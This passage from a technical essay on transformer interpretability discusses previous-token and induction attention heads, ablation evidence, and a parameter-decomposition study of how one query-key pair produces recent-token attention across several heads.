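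They also test whether induction heads matter because of their induction behaviour. In one task, Llama-3-8B has to recognise repeating letters from ten examples. Disabling the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores lowers its accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, while disabling random heads in the same layers lowers it only to 85.9%. Leaving the high-scoring heads running but blocking the attention that makes them induction heads lowers accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the damage comes from losing the induction behaviour.

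The same comparison would suit previous-token heads. Blocking only a head's attention to the previous token, and comparing the damage with that from removing the whole head, would show how much of the head's contribution depends on that attention. The softmax would redistribute the blocked attention to other tokens, so some of the damage could come from what the head copies from them.

A careful claim about a previous-token head needs to specify three things that the name leaves out.

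The choice of inputs can change a score. The score for the same hypothesis rose from 44% to 76% when only the choice of tokens changed. Olsson and colleagues note that without a start marker, their test sequences would give anomalously low scores to some heads that match repeated text in real data.

A circuit claim should state how much of the behaviour it explains and how that share was measured. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five heads with the strongest induction patterns eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repeated text, depending on the model. It would be equally natural to summarise either extreme as "these are the induction heads". If rare failures matter, the claim should also give the worst case, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a low average error can hide a large error on a few inputs.

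A circuit explanation should list the head's known exceptions, including which tokens trigger them and where the head attends instead, so that others can check whether their own text contains those tokens.

For L0H0, such a claim might be that on web text, at tokens where induction tends to help, an explanation that ignores how the head's attention varies with the text loses about three to five points of the gap that its induction heads account for. The claim would also include the exceptions from section six. For L4H11 in the indirect-object circuit, the claim would have to be narrower. The head matters in sentences from 15 templates, where the token it has to attend to is always a one-token name, and how much the explanation loses by treating the head as perfect there is unknown.

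## Is looking one token back a property of a single head?

Circuit explanations usually describe individual heads, such as L0H0 or L4H11, and treat a circuit as a list of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere question this choice. Their model has a clear previous-token head, L1H1, but the weights that make it attend to the previous token also make other heads in the same layer do so. They conclude that the behaviour is distributed across heads.

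They trained the model themselves. It has 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each, and it uses RoPE.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which the paper calls subcomponents. A rank-one matrix has a read direction $v$ and a write vector $u$, and it turns an input $x$ into

$$u\,(v \cdot x)$$

The output always points along $u$, and the input only determines its size and sign. The number $v \cdot x$ is the subcomponent's activation.

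One query matrix produces the queries for all the heads in a layer. In this model it outputs 768 numbers, 128 for each of the six heads, so the write vector of a query subcomponent (a "query part" for short) has six slices. A query part that belonged only to L1H1 would have zeros in the other five. Key parts have the same structure. In layer 1, no query or key part belongs to just one head, and most have some weight in all six slices.

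A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the parts so that the model would need as few of them as possible at any one token. They allowed 38,912 parts for the model's 24 matrices. About 10,000 stayed in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token.

### Finding the parts an input needs

A second network gives each part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies the part by a mask:

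$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

Here $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. If the importances are right, the model's output should be about the same for any $r$.

Training uses some random values of $r$ and some from an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values that change the output most. The adversary catches mistakes that a simpler test would miss. For example, if two parts add +3 and −3 to the same number, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant in a test that removes them together. The adversary can remove just one, which shifts the number by 3.

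After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts alone raise this to 0.895 and so look like a complete explanation, but the probability falls below 0.0005 when the adversary controls the remaining parts. A search with the adversary switched on finds a set of 150 parts instead.

Both sets include a path that looks one token back. In layer 3, attention moves the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost". Removing the part that writes this information at "lost" changes the model's top prediction to "his". The query and key parts that direct this attention are active on almost every token, so Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the move to general previous-token behaviour.

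The decomposition is still approximate. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. An adversary given more search steps can also do much more damage, with the KL divergence from the intact model's output rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160.

### One attention score as a sum over pairs

Once the query and key matrices are sums, so is every attention score. For head $h$ and offset $d = i - j$, leaving out the usual constant,

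$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot R_d\, u^h_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The sum runs over every pairing of a query part $c$ with a key part $c'$, and each pair contributes the product of three numbers:

- the activation of the query part at the current token;
- the match between the two parts' write vectors in this head, after RoPE has rotated them for the offset;
- the activation of the key part at the attended token.

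Layer 1 has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, which makes 720 pairs. The middle number comes from the weights alone, so plotting it against the offset doesn't require running any text through the model. Some pairs have nearly the same strength at every offset, while the strength of others changes a lot with the offset.

### The pair that looks back

L1H1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, on average. The largest parts of the layer's query and key matrices, q:316 and k:329, are needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Both have the most weight in L1H1 but also substantial weight in other heads. In L1H1 and several other heads, their interaction is strongest at small offsets and weak or negative further back.

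Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they removed query parts one at a time and measured average attention over a set of prompts. Only removing q:316 had a large effect, and it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally had much of it. But removing q:316 also removes every other pair that includes it, so the second test subtracts only the contribution of the pair q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens again collapsed in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong, though the paper shows this only for individual prompts, not as an average.

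The paper calls the combined evidence strong. In a shorter summary, Goodfire writes more cautiously that such pairs "seem to interact" to perform their role.

Parts that are almost always active can act as a positional term because of RoPE. If q:316 has an activation of about $a$ at every token and k:329 an activation of about $b$, the pair contributes

$$a\,b\,\big(u^h_{316} \cdot R_d\, u^h_{329}\big)$$

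which depends only on the offset. This is close to the product of the mean query and the mean key from section five. It is also a sum of 64 cosines, one for each rotating pair of coordinates in a head, so a single pair of parts could in principle produce a sharp peak one token back.

However, a part could be necessary on nearly every token even if its activation varied widely. Suppose the pair contributes 4 at offset 1 and 3 at offset 2 when the key part's activation is 1. The previous token then gets 2.7 times as much attention as the one before it. If the previous token's activation is only 0.6, its score falls to 2.4, and the token two back gets 1.8 times as much attention as the previous token. The published percentages don't rule this out. A plot of k:329's activation for different kinds of token would show how close the pair is to being purely positional.

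The paper's evidence is also more about recent tokens than the previous token. A curve that was high for the last five tokens would fit the description "strongest at small offsets", and the paper uses "recent token behavior" as the more general name.

### The same query part and syntax boundaries

Some of the remaining 40% of L1H1's attention depends on content. q:316 also pairs with k:119, a key part that the model needs on only 16% of tokens. These tokens are mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines, along with some common words such as "the" and "and".

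In the split from section five, this is the kind of content term that combines a constant query with a key that varies. q:316 is active whatever the current token is, and k:119 adds to the score only where there is a boundary token to attend to. The offset matters too, because the interaction is strongest some way back. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a different range for each head:

| Head | Attention to boundary tokens |
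|---|---|
| L1H0, L1H5 | A small number of tokens back |
| L1H1 | More attention to the current token when it is a boundary |
| L1H2 | Mild, and only in the very recent past |
| L1H3 | Less clear: certain boundary tokens, usually at short range |
| L1H4 | Many tokens back |

They read these ranges off plots. The entry for L1H1 is puzzling because the paper also lists L1H1 among the heads where the interaction is strongest at later offsets, which doesn't obviously lead to attention at offset 0.

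If the entry is right, it matches the exception at full stops in L0H0 (section six). That exception could come from either the query or the key. In L1H1, the decomposition suggests that the key is responsible, since q:316 is active on almost every token and k:119 is active mainly on boundaries.

In a third behaviour, attention often goes to the previous token because of its content. The query part q:308 is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and it pairs with two key parts, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". In "it is" and "there is", the matching word is the previous token. But position doesn't restrict attention to that word, and a verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. On a heatmap of short phrases, this behaviour could look like previous-token attention.

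These grammatical pairs are also spread less widely across heads. The interaction with "it" is strongest in L1H3, small in L1H5, and almost absent in the other four heads. So the method doesn't spread every behaviour across the whole layer.

### Do the heads carry different information?

If several heads look back at the same token, they could be copying the same information or different parts of it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the heads' combined value and output matrices, $W_{OV}$, to see whether they read from and write to the same directions in the residual stream. For reading, they compute $M = W_{OV}^\top W_{OV}$ for each head and then

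$$S = \frac{\langle M_a, M_b \rangle}{\lVert M_a \rVert\,\lVert M_b \rVert}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds them up. The result is 1 if two heads read from the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no direction in common. Two random heads of this size would score about 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.14. The published comparison also gives more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary more, with a random baseline adjusted to match.

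The heads' read overlaps are close to this baseline or slightly below it, and their write overlaps are close to it or slightly above. On the reading side, L1H1 overlaps with L1H0 and L1H2 about as much as random heads would, and much less with the others. According to the paper, this "weakly suggests" that the heads carry different information, perhaps because together they can read more of the previous token than one head could.

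Even that conclusion may be too strong. Random matrices also overlap very little, so a score near the baseline doesn't show that training divided the work between the heads. The comparison also uses tokens where k:329 matters, which is nearly all of them, so it covers everything these heads read and write, not just what is involved in looking back. And two heads can read different directions but still carry the same information, for example if both directions indicate that the previous token was a comma.

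A list in the paper's appendix illustrates this last problem. For each head, it gives the five value parts that align best with the head's $W_{OV}$, compared using tokens where k:119 matters. Two value parts appear for all six heads, one that responds to punctuation and symbols and one that distinguishes function words from content words. Large parts tend to rank highly for every head, which may explain some of the overlap, but the list gives little support to the idea that each head has its own subject.

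A direct test would stop one head from looking back, leave the others unchanged, and measure what later layers lose. In GPT-2 small, the edit to L4H11 described in section eight had little effect until the head's output was doubled, which suggests that heads in that model carry some of the same information.

### Would six separate heads look any different?

The finding that one query part serves several heads does not establish that the heads work together, because the method would probably give the same result if each head had learned to look back on its own.

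Under RoPE, a head that looks back whatever the tokens are needs a query that is nearly the same at every token. One way to get it is to read a direction $m$ that is present in every token's vector. Head $h$ then produces the query $u^h (m \cdot x)$, with its own $u^h$. Stacking the six heads gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} u^1\,(m \cdot x) \\ \vdots \\ u^6\,(m \cdot x) \end{pmatrix} = u\,(m \cdot x)$$

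which is a single rank-one part. The same applies to the keys. No cooperation between the heads is required, only that they read the same ever-present direction. Training also favours the merged version, because one part that the model needs at every token is cheaper than six.

In a forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader asked whether the paper's method depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens. One of the researchers replied that the previous-token pair is a counterexample, since the model uses it on almost every token. The researcher acknowledged, however, that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active at every position, which would be the case for six independent look-back circuits.

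So removing q:316 shows that the heads depend on a shared input direction, but it would reduce recent attention in all of them even if they had nothing else in common. Each head still determines its own offset, because it has its own softmax and its own slice of the two write vectors, which gives it its own curve of score against offset. L1H1 gives the previous token more attention than neighbouring heads do because of its own weights.

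Removing the slices one head at a time would help show whether a single head is responsible. If removing only L1H1's slice of q:316 hurt the model's predictions about as much as removing the whole part, the head would be a reasonable unit for this behaviour. If no single slice mattered much but removing all six did, the case for a distributed mechanism would be stronger.

A better argument against treating the head as a unit is that L1H1 does more than one thing. Within this head, the decomposition separates a nearly constant pair that favours recent tokens from a pair that responds to boundaries. "Previous-token head" describes only the first pair, which is a reason to describe L1H1 in more detail, whether or not other heads share its parts.

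We also don't know how much the parts depend on the training run. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, a part's closest match in another run had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, where 1 would be identical and untrained parts score 0.01. They aren't sure how much this matters, since a network may have more than one valid decomposition. The average covers thousands of parts, and the largest and most active ones could be more stable, so it would be useful to know whether a pair like q:316 and k:329 appears in every run.

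### Evidence from other models

Attention to recent tokens is also common outside this small model. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where attention goes in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. Excluding attention sinks, 8.1% of attention went to the previous token and 18.1% to the seven tokens before it. Those seven averaged about 2.6% each, roughly a third of the previous token's share. This fits a general preference for recent tokens with a peak at offset 1. But the figures pool all the heads, so they could reflect either a small group of dedicated previous-token heads or a slight preference in hundreds of heads.

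In small models trained on a narrower task, separate heads can handle separate offsets. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the first layer of a trained transformer has one head that copies the token one place back and another that copies the token two places back, both with sharp positional attention. "Looks one token back" describes the first of these heads well. A later head uses both copies to match longer contexts. Training on this task favors keeping the two offsets in separate heads, and training on ordinary text may favor it less strongly.

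Parameter decomposition is also compatible with interpreting individual heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a later version of the approach to study the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, and interprets the circuit's heads one by one. L3H0, for example, detects that a name has appeared before.

Some follow-up work uses the same 67-million-parameter model to study other questions. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* fine-tunes individual parts, including one that responds only to German. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compares ways of grouping parts into larger mechanisms. Neither tests the claim about previous-token attention, which is based on one layer of one model.

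GPT-2 small would be an informative model to try next because it doesn't use RoPE. Without RoPE, two parts with constant activations add the same amount to the score at every offset, and the softmax cancels that amount. A previous-token head in GPT-2 must therefore use parts whose activations change along the text. Decomposing L4H11 could show whether those activations follow a token's position or its identity, which the experiments in section four left open.
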